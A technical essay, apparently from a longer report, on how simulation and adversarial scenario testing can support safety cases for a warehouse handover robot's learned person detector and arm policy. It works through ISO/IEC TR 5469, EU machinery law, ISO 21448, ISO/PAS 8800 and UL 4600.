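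Before the results can support approval, the developer has to verify and validate the simulator. This includes showing that it suits the purpose, can reveal faults, has correct code and produces output that matches real-world measurements. For a person detector, the images matter most. TR 5469 mentions one possible argument that simulated images are realistic, which is that human observers can't tell them from real ones. That is weak evidence on its own, because the report also warns that tiny, noise-like changes to an image can change a deep network's answer. A direct comparison would show the detector real and simulated versions of the same scenes and check whether it misses the same people.

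Physical tests cover far fewer situations than simulated ones, but they reveal effects that are difficult to simulate, such as hardware delays in feedback loops. Delays matter for the detector because, when a worker walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm approaching at 1 metre per second, every extra tenth of a second between camera and brake uses up 26 centimetres of the separation distance. The amount of physical testing needed also depends on the claim. For the stopping function, TR 5469 describes repeating the final on-site test several times and analysing the results statistically. For human detection, it describes tests with a large database, whose size depends on the target failure rate and the desired confidence.

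TR 5469 does not specify how much simulation is enough. It lists "test coverage size", the quantity of simulation sufficient to justify the safety argument, as a consideration, so the developer has to propose a figure and defend it. TR 5469 also notes that simulator design is not typically standardised, and that developers explain the design and reviewers examine it during certification. The assessor therefore needs someone who understands simulators as well as someone who understands protective stops.

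### The planned requirements

TR 5469 only gives guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should set requirements. DIN's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as setting requirements for processes, methods and architectures, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI's proposal notice, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. Part 3 is to contain application examples.

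The ISO/IEC catalogue entry for Part 1 of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists May 2024 as the project's registration date. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to that part's entry.

TR 5469 covers AI used to design and develop safety functions, and the planned Part 1 adds AI used to verify them. Part 1 would therefore cover an adversarial scenario generator that relies on a learned model, like the statistical model that Kanwal and colleagues retrained after every run, if the generator's results supported a claim about the protective stop. The manufacturer might then have to justify the generator as well as the detector. A generator that varies the scenes by fixed rules would avoid this issue.

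ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), a short technical report on machine learning in machinery, relates the subject to the risk assessment in ISO 12100. Its contents page lists examples with and without safety implications, but its scope excludes safety systems that use AI, including safety-related sensors. The report is therefore more relevant to the arm policy than to the person detector.

### Which detectors need a notified body

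The European Union's Machinery Regulation determines who has to examine the detector, though it does not grade it either. Its list of products that need assessment by a notified body has two machine learning categories: self-evolving safety components sold separately, and machinery with such a system built in. A supplier that sells the detector separately has to obtain the assessment. If the robot maker develops its own detector, the robot maker has to obtain it, and the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole robot.

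A detector that goes on learning in the warehouse clearly belongs on the list. Most manufacturers would train the network, freeze its weights and sell every robot with the same copy, and the text is unclear about that case. In ordinary language, a frozen network doesn't evolve at all, because it always responds to a given image in the same way, and that favours leaving it off the list. But the wording also refers to machine learning approaches, and a frozen network got its behaviour from data just as a changing one did. It is also just as hard to inspect, which is a good reason to want an outside assessor.

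TR 5469 makes the narrow reading seem even odder. Under its classification, AI at levels A1 to C may learn only during development. AI may learn in service only at level D, where it can't affect the safety function. On the narrow reading, the legal list covers only networks that keep learning, so it would include detectors that the guidance doesn't accommodate and leave out the ones that manufacturers are most likely to sell. A technical report has no authority over the meaning of a regulation, so this doesn't prove that lawmakers meant to include frozen networks, but it does make the narrow reading a risky basis for a product.

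Wrongly relying on internal control is also the worse mistake, because the manufacturer has then sold robots without an assessment that the law required, while one who involves a notified body unnecessarily loses only time and money. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, it is safer for the maker of a frozen detector to ask a notified body before finalizing the test plan.

### What the AI Act still adds

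The EU's AI Act was due to add its own requirements for AI safety components in machinery, on matters such as data governance, cybersecurity and quality management. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that. Lawmakers agreed on it in May 2026, and the final text is dated 8 July. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online commentary that quotes the recitals, lawmakers moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I to avoid overlaps between the two laws.

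EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI requirements and standards, manufacturers may gain a presumption of conformity from harmonised standards written for the AI Act, if those standards cover the relevant safety requirements.

So far, this helps little with the detector. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the AI Act's harmonised standards had appeared by then. That standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. Meeting such a standard can show that a company controls its training data and keeps records, but not how often its network misses a crouching worker.

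Ståhl and Romani object that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create a protection that the law doesn't contain. They are right about that, and the interim arrangement does leave the detector without AI-specific legal requirements like those in the Act. But EUROGIP points out that the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full, and a protective stop that regularly failed to detect people would hardly satisfy them. However, there is no agreed way to show that a learned stop satisfies them.

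For a robot that goes on sale in spring 2027, the manufacturer would therefore compile the evidence, probably using TR 5469 as a guide. A notified body would examine it if the detector is on the list, or if the manufacturer decides not to rely on the narrow reading. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor TR 5469 specifies how many simulated runs are enough, and two notified bodies could reasonably demand different amounts. The manufacturer would do well to agree with the assessor on the simulator checks, the scenarios and the acceptance criteria before running the tests. Otherwise, even a large number of runs may not provide the evidence the assessor needs.

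### Can a learned detector carry PL d?

Many safety engineers would refuse to use a learned detector for a safety function that requires a high performance level. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, supports much of their reasoning. The methods used to build AI differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so developers can't show that they followed established good practice. No generally agreed practice for AI has replaced it. The Institution recommends caution where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe, which is the case for a protective stop next to a moving arm.

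The guidance does not impose a ban, however. It accepts that developers will have to fill the gap with alternative safety arguments, and TR 5469 describes two elements of such an argument, redundancy and statistical evidence. Redundancy means that several networks try to detect people and the robot stops if any of them does. Developers can use separate teams, training data, labelling rules and types of sensor so that the networks fail in different situations. Statistical evidence can support an upper limit on errors at a stated confidence, provided the test data resemble real use, but it can't establish an absolute limit. TR 5469 allows such evidence to help justify Class III technology as well as Class II, which is hard to reconcile with its own statement that no adequate methods for Class III were known.

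The case for redundancy depends on whether the networks fail independently. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 approach in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same approach once in 100 million times, which is better than the 1 in 60 million that corresponded to PL d above. But if the second detector also misses 1 in 100 of the approaches that the first one misses, the pair fails once in a million approaches, which is 60 times too often. A correlation that small is easy to overlook. Two networks trained on different photographs may still both miss a worker bent over under a dark tarpaulin.

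TR 5469 suggests using verification and simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common cause of failure. Adversarial search is well suited to challenging such a claim because it can look for scenes in which both detectors miss the same person. One confirmed scene shows that the simple multiplication is unsafe, but finding none doesn't rule such scenes out, so "demonstrate" overstates what simulation can do here. The developer would still need evidence of how often joint misses occur in real use, and confirming a rate as low as 1 in 60 million requires a great deal of data.

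On present evidence, the cautious engineers have the better case when learned networks are the worker's only protection from the arm. Their case is much weaker against a mixed design. If the robot keeps its laser scanner, the scanner can trigger the protective stop at PL d, and the learned detector can slow the arm earlier when it recognises someone about to step into the zone. TR 5469 assigns usage level C to AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. It also mentions this kind of redesign as a remedy when developers can't test a learned component adequately.

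The design works only if the detector can add stops but never cancel them. If the software is allowed to override the scanner because the network has classified an object as a trolley, the worker's safety depends on the network again, and the detector is back at level A1. A detector that can only add stops gives the manufacturer additional protection, but not the uninterrupted work that made the detector attractive.

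The mixed design may also change the legal position. If the scanner alone ensures the protective stop, the manufacturer can argue that the detector ensures no safety function and stays off the notified body's list, whether or not its weights are frozen. Ståhl and Romani worry that a narrower legal definition of "safety component" could similarly take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. An assessor can test the manufacturer's argument by switching the detector off and checking that the robot still stops in time for everyone the risk assessment covers. The argument fails if the manufacturer has shortened the scanner's stopping distance because the detector usually slows the arm first.

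## Using scenario results under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers road vehicles, so the maker of the handover robot can borrow its method but can't claim conformity with it. ISO (2022) limits the standard to functions in series-production road vehicles and excludes mopeds. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues explain in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) that German rules accept compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment of an automated vehicle. The robot's maker doesn't get this benefit and has to persuade the assessor that the standard's reasoning also applies to the robot.

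The method is still worth borrowing because it deals with the kind of failure that a performance level leaves out. The standard covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. Broken components and coding errors belong to a different automotive standard, ISO 26262. The scope of ISO 21448 includes systems whose safety depends on understanding their surroundings through complex sensors and algorithms, and its introduction singles out machine learning as an area where such gaps matter. The arm policy fits that description well, although it is not in a car.

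ISO's committee draft *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality* applies principles similar to those of ISO 21448 to earth-moving machinery. It excludes machines with "self-evolving behaviour/online learning" outside development, which matches the narrow reading of "self-evolving" in the EU's Machinery Regulation. No such draft covers the handover robot. The July 2026 working draft for the second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, so far covers only road vehicles.

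### From a hidden hand to an injury

A functional insufficiency causes a harmful reaction only in combination with a triggering condition, the specific condition in a scenario that sets off the reaction. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The insufficiency is poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle.

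Suppose an adversarial search for the handover robot produces a run in which a worker in a thick winter jacket reaches for a part. The cuff hides the worker's fingers, so the arm policy keeps advancing as if no hand had arrived. The arm presses the part into the worker's palm, and the force exceeds the limit for a hand before the monitor stops the arm. The triggering condition is the hidden fingers, and the hazardous behaviour is that the arm keeps advancing after the part reaches the hand.

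Serious harm takes more than that, because the hand usually has room to move back unless there is a shelf behind it, and the worker may still pull free. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) gives a driving example with the same structure. A car fails to recognise sheets of ice on a truck ahead and doesn't increase its distance, but this injures someone only if the ice falls and hits the car.

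The manufacturer has to define "hazardous behaviour" itself. Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 never defines the term, even though several of its other definitions depend on it. They propose "behavior of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", which is too general to use for scoring each run in a search. A usable definition for this robot might be that the arm advances more than 5 millimetres after the part touches a hand.

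### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a worker with bare hands faces the robot and takes the part | Area 2: the jacket cuff, once the search has found it |
| Unknown | Area 4: situations nobody has considered that the robot happens to handle safely | Area 3: the jacket cuff, before the search found it |

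Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) write in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that the goal is to evaluate and reduce the risk in the two hazardous areas. Finding the cuff scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2 but does not make the robot less dangerous. Only a successful fix moves the scenario to Area 1.

### One failure from discovery to retest

The team first has to establish that the failure is real. ISO 21448 calls a condition a "potential triggering condition" until someone has shown that it can produce the reaction. A simulated run alone leaves the cuff in that category, at least until someone shows that the simulator handles fabric and camera images well enough. The team could put the same jacket on a dummy arm with a force sensor in its palm and repeat the handover on the real robot.

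The next step is analysis, which clause 7 covers. If the specification didn't include covered hands, the gap is in the specification, and the team has to decide whether the robot should serve people in thick jackets at all. If it did include them, the policy performs worse than it should. Foreseeable misuse, such as a child in the shop grabbing the gripper, can also be a triggering condition, but the standard doesn't cover deliberate tampering.

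The team also evaluates the hazard under clause 6. Putze and colleagues explain that this step reduces severity and controllability to yes-or-no questions. A hazard drops out if it causes no harm or if people can generally control it. The step doesn't consider how often the situation arises. Putze and colleagues criticise the standard for giving no reason for this simplification. It is a crude way to measure risk, but it is unusually convenient for adversarial results because a failure found by a search can enter the process without a frequency estimate, which the search couldn't have supplied.

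Clause 7 requires that the overall residual risk be below the acceptance criteria and that no known scenario could pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. For the shop robot, a confirmed failure with small children would therefore block release, even if children made up such a tiny share of customers that the overall risk met the criteria.

The headings of clause 8 list several kinds of fix. The team could modify the system by retraining the policy on covered hands or by adding a simple contact sensor that stops the arm from advancing. It could restrict the function so that the robot never hands over a part in front of a shelf. It could also give authority to the worker by having the robot put the part on a tray for the worker to pick up.

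Clause 10 then covers testing the fix against scenarios that are now known, with separate headings for sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system. This division suits a car with separate perception and planning software. If the arm policy turns camera images directly into movements, no intermediate result shows whether it detected the hand, so most of the evidence has to come from testing the whole robot.

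The triggering condition is a covered hand, not that particular jacket, so rerunning the original scenario once isn't enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends linking each cause of a hazard to a class of scenarios and giving each class its own required coverage and statistical confidence. For a covered hand, the class would include gloves, long sleeves, and different fabrics and lighting.

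Success in one part of such a class doesn't guarantee success in another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this with networks that detect cars in laser scans. They chose thresholds for rejecting uncertain detections that kept the share of errors among accepted detections below set limits, then used the same thresholds in different conditions. When they treated each frame as independent, the detectors exceeded some of the limits at long range and in rain. In rain, a standard measure of how well uncertainty separates right from wrong detections didn't fall, so it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

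But frames from the same recording resemble one another. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither of their datasets was large enough to show that the detectors met any of the limits. The same caution applies to simulated handovers, because ten thousand runs with slightly different positions of one cuff are much closer to one test than to ten thousand.

The retest resolves the cuff case, but clause 11 also requires the manufacturer to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) lists real-world exploration and long-term fleet tests among the recommended methods. The manufacturer needs a criterion for judging whether such tests have succeeded and a way of testing against it.

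### From tolerable harm to a test target

In ISO 21448, an acceptance criterion describes the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. It can be a number, such as a maximum rate of accidents, or a qualitative principle, such as reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. A validation target is a value that the manufacturer uses to argue that the robot meets the criterion. ISO's example is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. One criterion may need several validation targets.

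For cars, traffic statistics can supply the criterion. Betschinske and colleagues describe the standard's example of an emergency braking system, which must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Dividing the total distance driven in a year by the number of such collisions gives the average distance between them, and a safety factor makes the requirement stricter. The robot manufacturer would need the number of hand injuries per million parts that workers pass to one another, which few warehouses are likely to have recorded. The manufacturer will have to defend whatever substitute it chooses.

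Annex C.2 of the standard shows how to turn a tolerable rate of harm into a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour. This is useful because hazardous behaviour is more frequent than harm, and testers can observe it without anyone getting hurt. The formula, as Putze and colleagues reproduce it, is

*A* = *R* × *P*(E|HB) × *P*(C|E) × *P*(S|C)

*A* is the tolerable rate of harm, and *R* is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. *P*(E|HB) is the probability that the behaviour occurs in circumstances where it can do harm, such as a shelf behind the hand. *P*(C|E) is the probability that the person then can't avoid the harm, and *P*(S|C) is the probability that the outcome is severe.

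With illustrative values of 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour for *A* and probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the calculation is

*R* = 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 10⁻⁸ / 0.005 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The arm may therefore keep pushing into a hand at most once in 500,000 hours, or once in 30 million handovers at 60 an hour. The target of 1 hazardous contact in 100,000 handovers is 300 times looser. A manufacturer that adopted both figures would have to tighten the target or show that contacts lead to severe injury far less often than these probabilities imply.

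The validation target follows from *R*. At 95% confidence, it would be about 1.5 million hours of operation without an occurrence (a later section explains the calculation). According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 doesn't set the confidence level, so that is another choice to justify.

### Where the formula can mislead

Annex C is informative, and Putze and colleagues found three problems with its formula, all of which affect the robot.

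The probabilities may depend on what triggered the behaviour. Suppose workers wear thick jackets mainly in the cold loading bay, where the aisles are narrow and workers usually have a shelf behind them. The chance that the hand is against something solid might be 0.1 across the warehouse but 0.5 in handovers with a covered hand. The tolerable rate for the cuff failure then falls by a factor of five, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

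The formula also treats one hazardous behaviour as the only cause of the harm. If the arm can injure a hand both by pushing too far and by closing the gripper too early, the two behaviours have to share the tolerable rate. Putze and colleagues propose adding the contributions of all known combinations of trigger, behaviour and hazardous event. The sum leaves out any combination that isn't known, so it includes nothing from Area 3.

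Finally, the annex assumes that the three probabilities are known from field data, but they can depend on the system. For example, a retrained arm policy might move handover points closer to the shelves. The probability that a hand gets trapped would then rise, even though the workers, the warehouse and the rest of the robot stayed the same. Figures from an earlier policy therefore need checking after retraining.

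Another part of the annex, C.6.3.2, is more helpful for simulation because it separates how often a trigger occurs from how the system responds to it. Betschinske and colleagues give the general form as

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of trigger × *P*(hazardous behaviour | trigger)

If a cuff covers the worker's fingers in 1 of every 500 handovers, this happens 0.12 times an hour at 60 handovers an hour. To stay within 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the arm may keep pushing in at most 1 in 60,000 of those cases, even if no other cause uses any of the tolerance. In the shop, perhaps 1 customer in 5 wears a long-sleeved coat in winter. At the same handover rate, this would produce 12 such cases an hour, and the limit would be 1 in 6 million.

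The two factors can come from different sources. Staff can count covered hands in the warehouse, while a credible simulator can estimate how often the arm fails when a hand is covered. If each estimate has 95% confidence, their product has at least 90% confidence. Putze's slides likewise list the response to a trigger, but not the trigger's frequency, among the things simulation can estimate. But the simulated handovers have to represent covered hands as they really occur, so the failure share from an adversarial search can't be used for this estimate.

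Patel and Jung add that C.6.3.2 assumes a single environment and doesn't state what holds in another. The manufacturer therefore needs a new test before it can use an estimate from the bright main hall for the dim loading bay.

### What the standard requires and what it only suggests

ISO 21448 has few firm requirements for its length. Putze and colleagues found that sentences with "shall", the word ISO uses for requirements, appear only in the objectives of each clause and are quite abstract. Clauses 6, 7 and 9 don't require anyone to quantify risk, but a manufacturer that chooses a numerical criterion for harm must also estimate the risk numerically.

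Simulation is clearly acceptable as a test method. The standard's introduction lists it alongside test-track driving and long-term vehicle tests, although an introduction doesn't impose requirements. According to Betschinske and colleagues, clause 9 requires the manufacturer to justify each test method by its suitability for showing that the system meets the acceptance criteria, and the methods together must cover the relevant scenarios sufficiently. They found no agreed threshold for "sufficiently" in the research literature, though a robot maker can propose one.

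No heading in ISO 21448's published table of contents is about validating simulators or other test tools, though the text under the headings may cover it. Either way, because a test method must be justified, an assessor has good reason to ask whether the simulator is accurate enough, which a later section discusses.

ISO 21448 covers machine learning in subclause D.2, "Implications for machine learning". The subclause takes up about six pages in the draft standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2021), and *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists it under the same title in the published version. Annex D is informative, so D.2 offers makers of learned controllers only guidance.

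### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned components

ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a publicly available specification on AI safety in road vehicles, is more specific, but it too applies to the robot only by analogy. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked case for BSI, Hawkins (2025) applies the specification to a network that detects stop signs. The steps transfer well to the arm policy.

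The case begins with a safety analysis of the whole vehicle, which determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers turn this limit into requirements for the network. It has to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then turn these requirements into a score they can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors. The network has to reach that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign.

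For the robot, a comparable requirement might be that the arm stops advancing within 5 millimetres of touching a hand, whether the hand is bare, partly covered or fully hidden. A scenario generator can vary these factors directly, and each simulated run then has a clear pass or fail result, as ISO/PAS 8800 requires for every test case of an AI component.

Hawkins also describes two separate uses of synthetic data. The training images contained too little heavy rain, so the developers added artificial examples. To verify the finished network, people who had not worked on its development built a different dataset. It included extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, and used altered images where real ones weren't available. A robot maker could likewise have its developers retrain on one set of generated failures and a separate team generate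 the scenarios for verification.

The purpose of the verification was to find the point at which the network stops working. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. A search could find a similar limit for the robot, such as the policy being reliable only until a cuff covers 60% of the fingers. When a component meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. That team could then add ordinary code that holds the part still whenever the camera sees too little of the hand. Here, the failures help the manufacturer's case because they show where this restriction has to begin.

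In the stop-sign case, suppose each of 20 signs appeared in the same number of frames. A network that detected 19 of them in every frame and the twentieth in none would meet the 95% requirement, yet the car would drive past the twentieth sign. Similarly, a policy could succeed in 99.9% of handovers and still fail every time one particular worker reaches out in a particular glove. Adversarial search is good at finding such clusters of failures, so the requirement should limit the failure rate under each important condition as well as overall.

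### Does scenario generation shrink the unknown hazardous area?

Supporters of scenario generation can say that it shrinks Area 3, and they are literally right. When the search found the cuff and the team confirmed it on the real robot, Area 3 lost one scenario. If the search finds forty such scenarios and the team fixes them all, the robot no longer fails in forty situations where it once would have. Analysis on paper might not have found them.

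The number of failures found, forty, is a poor measure of a manufacturer's progress towards clause 11, because it could be the same whether few or many unknown hazardous scenarios remain in Area 3. Suppose all the unknown hazardous scenarios together produce hazardous behaviour 10⁻⁵ times an hour, and each of the forty accounts for 10⁻⁹. Fixing them removes 4 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.4% of the total, while a single scenario that the search missed could account for half.

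The number of failed runs can also overstate what the team has learned, because five hundred failures may all come from one triggering condition. Retraining can undo earlier successes, so it may move scenarios from Area 1 into Area 3 until someone tests them again. A fix that doesn't change the policy, such as the contact sensor, carries less of this risk.

A more careful argument is that the search has stopped finding anything new. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method for estimating the probability that a type of scenario is still missing from a set of driving data. But that reasoning suits data from ordinary operation, where situations appear at their natural frequency. An adversarial search may stop finding new failures because it has exhausted the variations its settings allow. If the generator can't simulate a wet floor, the search will never find a failure that a wet floor causes.

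A search just before release is more informative if it still finds new kinds of failure every day. Area 3 is then evidently not close to empty, and the manufacturer has a good reason to delay the release.

For clause 11, the robot maker therefore needs observations that no generator has selected. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing field tests for vehicles, including simulation and scenario-based testing, and found that none could fully replace them. A sensible equivalent of a field test for the robot is a long pilot in a real warehouse. The robot would handle light parts with the monitor active, and the maker would record every near miss. The search can make the pilot safer by finding failures for the maker to fix beforehand, and each surprise in the pilot can reveal a new factor for the generator to vary.

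Clause 13 requires continued monitoring in the field after release, including checking whether the earlier estimate of risk was accurate. If the logs showed that cuffs cover workers' hands in 1 of every 50 handovers rather than 1 in 500, the policy's permitted failure rate in those handovers would drop from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 600,000, and the earlier test results might no longer be enough.

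## Using scenario results under UL 4600

A manufacturer that follows ISO 21448 ends up with confirmed failures, retests, estimated rates and pilot records. UL 4600 covers how to combine such material into a safety case, an argument that the product is acceptably safe. "We're standardizing the safety case," Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the technical work, said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. According to a summary by UL, the organisation behind the standard, it requires a safety case and prescribes the topics the case must address, but sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk.

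UL 4600 also sets no minimum amount of testing. According to UL Solutions (2023), a testing company related to the publisher, the safety case must instead include an argument that analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and road tests are robust enough together, both for the first release and for each software update. Simulated adversarial tests can be part of that mix.

The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), dated 17 March 2023. In August 2026, the catalogue history for the previous edition, ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), listed no edition after the third. UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE) now publishes the standard.

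### Prompt elements

Chapters 5 to 17 of UL 4600 set out what the safety case should contain. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that these chapters consist of numbered clauses with more detailed entries called prompt elements. Koopman describes the prompts as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to detecting black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road.

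UL 4600 grades each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. For example, prompt 5.4.3.2 requires measurements from use to back up evidence about things that are hard to reproduce, while prompt 6.5.1.3 only highly recommends using early warning measures to estimate the risk that remains after mitigation. A further category, "pitfall", covers mistakes to avoid.

In the scope section of the third edition, UL (2023) requires the manufacturer to consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable, but the product doesn't have to handle every situation the prompts describe. The manufacturer may exclude a situation from the operating domain if it argues that the exclusion is safe. In UL's example, a car's operating domain excludes snow. The safety case still has to cover unforecast snow, by arguing that the car can stop in its lane and will need to do so rarely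 enough. Similarly, if the handover robot's manufacturer excludes workers in thick gloves, it has to explain what the robot does when someone forgets to take them off.

The prompts can also improve an adversarial search by giving the scenario generator more conditions to vary. UL states that its lists are not exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them. A failure that the search finds and the team confirms is a good candidate for a new entry.

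### Who assesses the safety case

Conformity requires both a self-assessment and an independent assessment, as ULSE's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) confirms. According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, experts from the development team examine the technical substance in the self-assessment, while the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence.

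According to the same answers, the independent assessor may be an employee of the manufacturer, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside body. He last updated the answers in September 2021, and the change list in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) includes revised assessment requirements. A manufacturer planning to use its own assessor should check the third edition first.

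A successful assessment doesn't earn a special certification mark. The assessment report states how far the manufacturer has met the standard's requirements, but it doesn't disclose the safety case. ULSE notes that companies may also use UL 4600 only as guidance. Waymo and Aurora both refer to it in their published safety documents. If a supplier tells a warehouse operator that its robot "conforms to UL 4600", the operator should ask to see the safety case, because the operator can't tell from that claim what risk the supplier accepted. An in-house assessor also can't replace a notified body where EU machinery law requires one.

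### Whether the handover robot is in scope

UL 4600 covers much more than cars. UL's summary mentions mining, agriculture, maintenance and light drones, but the standard's detailed content is narrower. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), used light road vehicles as its concrete example. According to its scope, many prompts would also apply to other ground vehicles, but UL had not specifically tried to write extensive lists for other applications. The third edition added examples for autonomous trucks.

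The handover robot drives itself through the warehouse, so it plausibly counts as a vehicle that can operate in an autonomous mode. Handing parts to workers doesn't put the robot outside the scope of UL 4600, because the standard covers interactions with people who aren't operating the vehicle, such as pedestrians. The safety monitor doesn't exclude the robot either, because the monitor is part of it.

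UL 4600 assumes operation without human supervision, and its scope excludes safety credit for a person who performs or supervises the driving. Suppose an employee watches ten robots on a screen and can stop any of them. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer can't count on the employee's intervention when arguing under UL 4600 that hazardous contacts are rare. The standard covers whether the robot obeys the stop command, but not whether the employee notices the danger in time. The supervised robot is therefore only partly in scope, unless the manufacturer can show that it is acceptably safe with nobody watching. The same limit applies to a pilot deployment in which an employee stands beside the robot with a hand on the stop button.

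Assessing the handover also requires other standards. UL leaves the details of a product's intended function to end-product standards, and the details of mechanical hazards such as sharp edges and pinch points to existing standards and practice. For the warehouse robot, ISO 10218 is the obvious place to look for contact limits. The manufacturer would have to write its own prompts about grasping, releasing and passing a part to someone who isn't looking.

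### Learning, data, simulation and tools

According to UL's summary, the standard covers the validation of functions based on machine learning. The scope of the third edition adds two topics that bear directly on adversarial tests: the effect of inaccurate, incomplete or biased training and test data, and the effect of imprecise, inaccurate or incomplete simulation models. The scope also includes defects in engineering tools, and tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is trustworthy enough for its role in development.

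An adversarial search biases its test data by design, and the safety case should explain how. Accidental bias is more dangerous. For example, if every virtual worker has the hands of an average adult man, the tests may look thorough but leave out much of the workforce.

Koopman's other writings explain what can go wrong with simulation, although they lack the standard's authority. In *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue that the choice of scenarios matters as much as the accuracy of the simulator. Developers have to validate the simulator for whatever the safety case relies on, which might include holding its code and model data to a standard for safety-critical software. For the handover robot, they would have to validate contact forces and grip, but perhaps not wall colour, unless the policy's cameras are sensitive to it.

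They also point out that developers can simulate a rare event instead of waiting for it in the field, but can't learn from simulation which rare events matter. Someone still has to observe the real world for long enough to find out, though a vehicle with a human driver can collect much of the data. The robot's maker could likewise film workers handing parts to one another before any robot arrives.

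Unlike the ISO standards, UL 4600 is free to read online after registration, so a manufacturer can check the clauses on learning, simulation and tools before planning tests. UL (2019) also released the December 2019 voting draft, which is almost identical to the first edition. The draft is useful background, but the standard has been revised twice since, so a manufacturer cannot use the draft to claim conformity with the current text.

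### Measuring whether a claim still holds

ISO 21448 calls for monitoring in the field, and UL 4600 ties such monitoring to individual claims in the safety case through safety performance indicators, which the safety case must include. Koopman's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) breaks an indicator down into a measured quantity, a threshold and a claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the manufacturer has to find out why. A measurement without a threshold or a claim may be useful for engineering, but it isn't a safety performance indicator.

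The figure for covered hands from the previous section can become such an indicator. The claim is that a cuff covers the worker's fingers in at most 1 of every 500 handovers, and the measurement is the share of covered hands in the robots' camera logs. If a cold winter pushes the share above 1 in 500, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt. The manufacturer could then stop handovers in the loading bay, or slow the arm there, until it has revised its risk estimate.

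This is a leading indicator because it can warn of harm before it occurs. A lagging indicator counts events that have already happened, such as hazardous contacts. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone.

The lagging indicator for the robot's main target works only across a fleet. If the fleet completes 500,000 handovers in a month, the target of 1 in 100,000 allows an average of five hazardous contacts, so one contact doesn't disprove the claim. Ten or more would be strong evidence against it, because a fleet exactly on target would have that many in only about 3% of months. Unlike the safety monitor, which stops one robot in a fraction of a second, the indicator may take a month to show that the safety case is wrong.

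A particularly useful indicator for adversarial test evidence would count near misses that involve a condition the scenario generator can't vary. Its threshold is zero because the corresponding claim is that the generator covers every condition that matters in the warehouse. If the generator has no setting for wet floors, a single near miss on a wet floor would falsify that claim.

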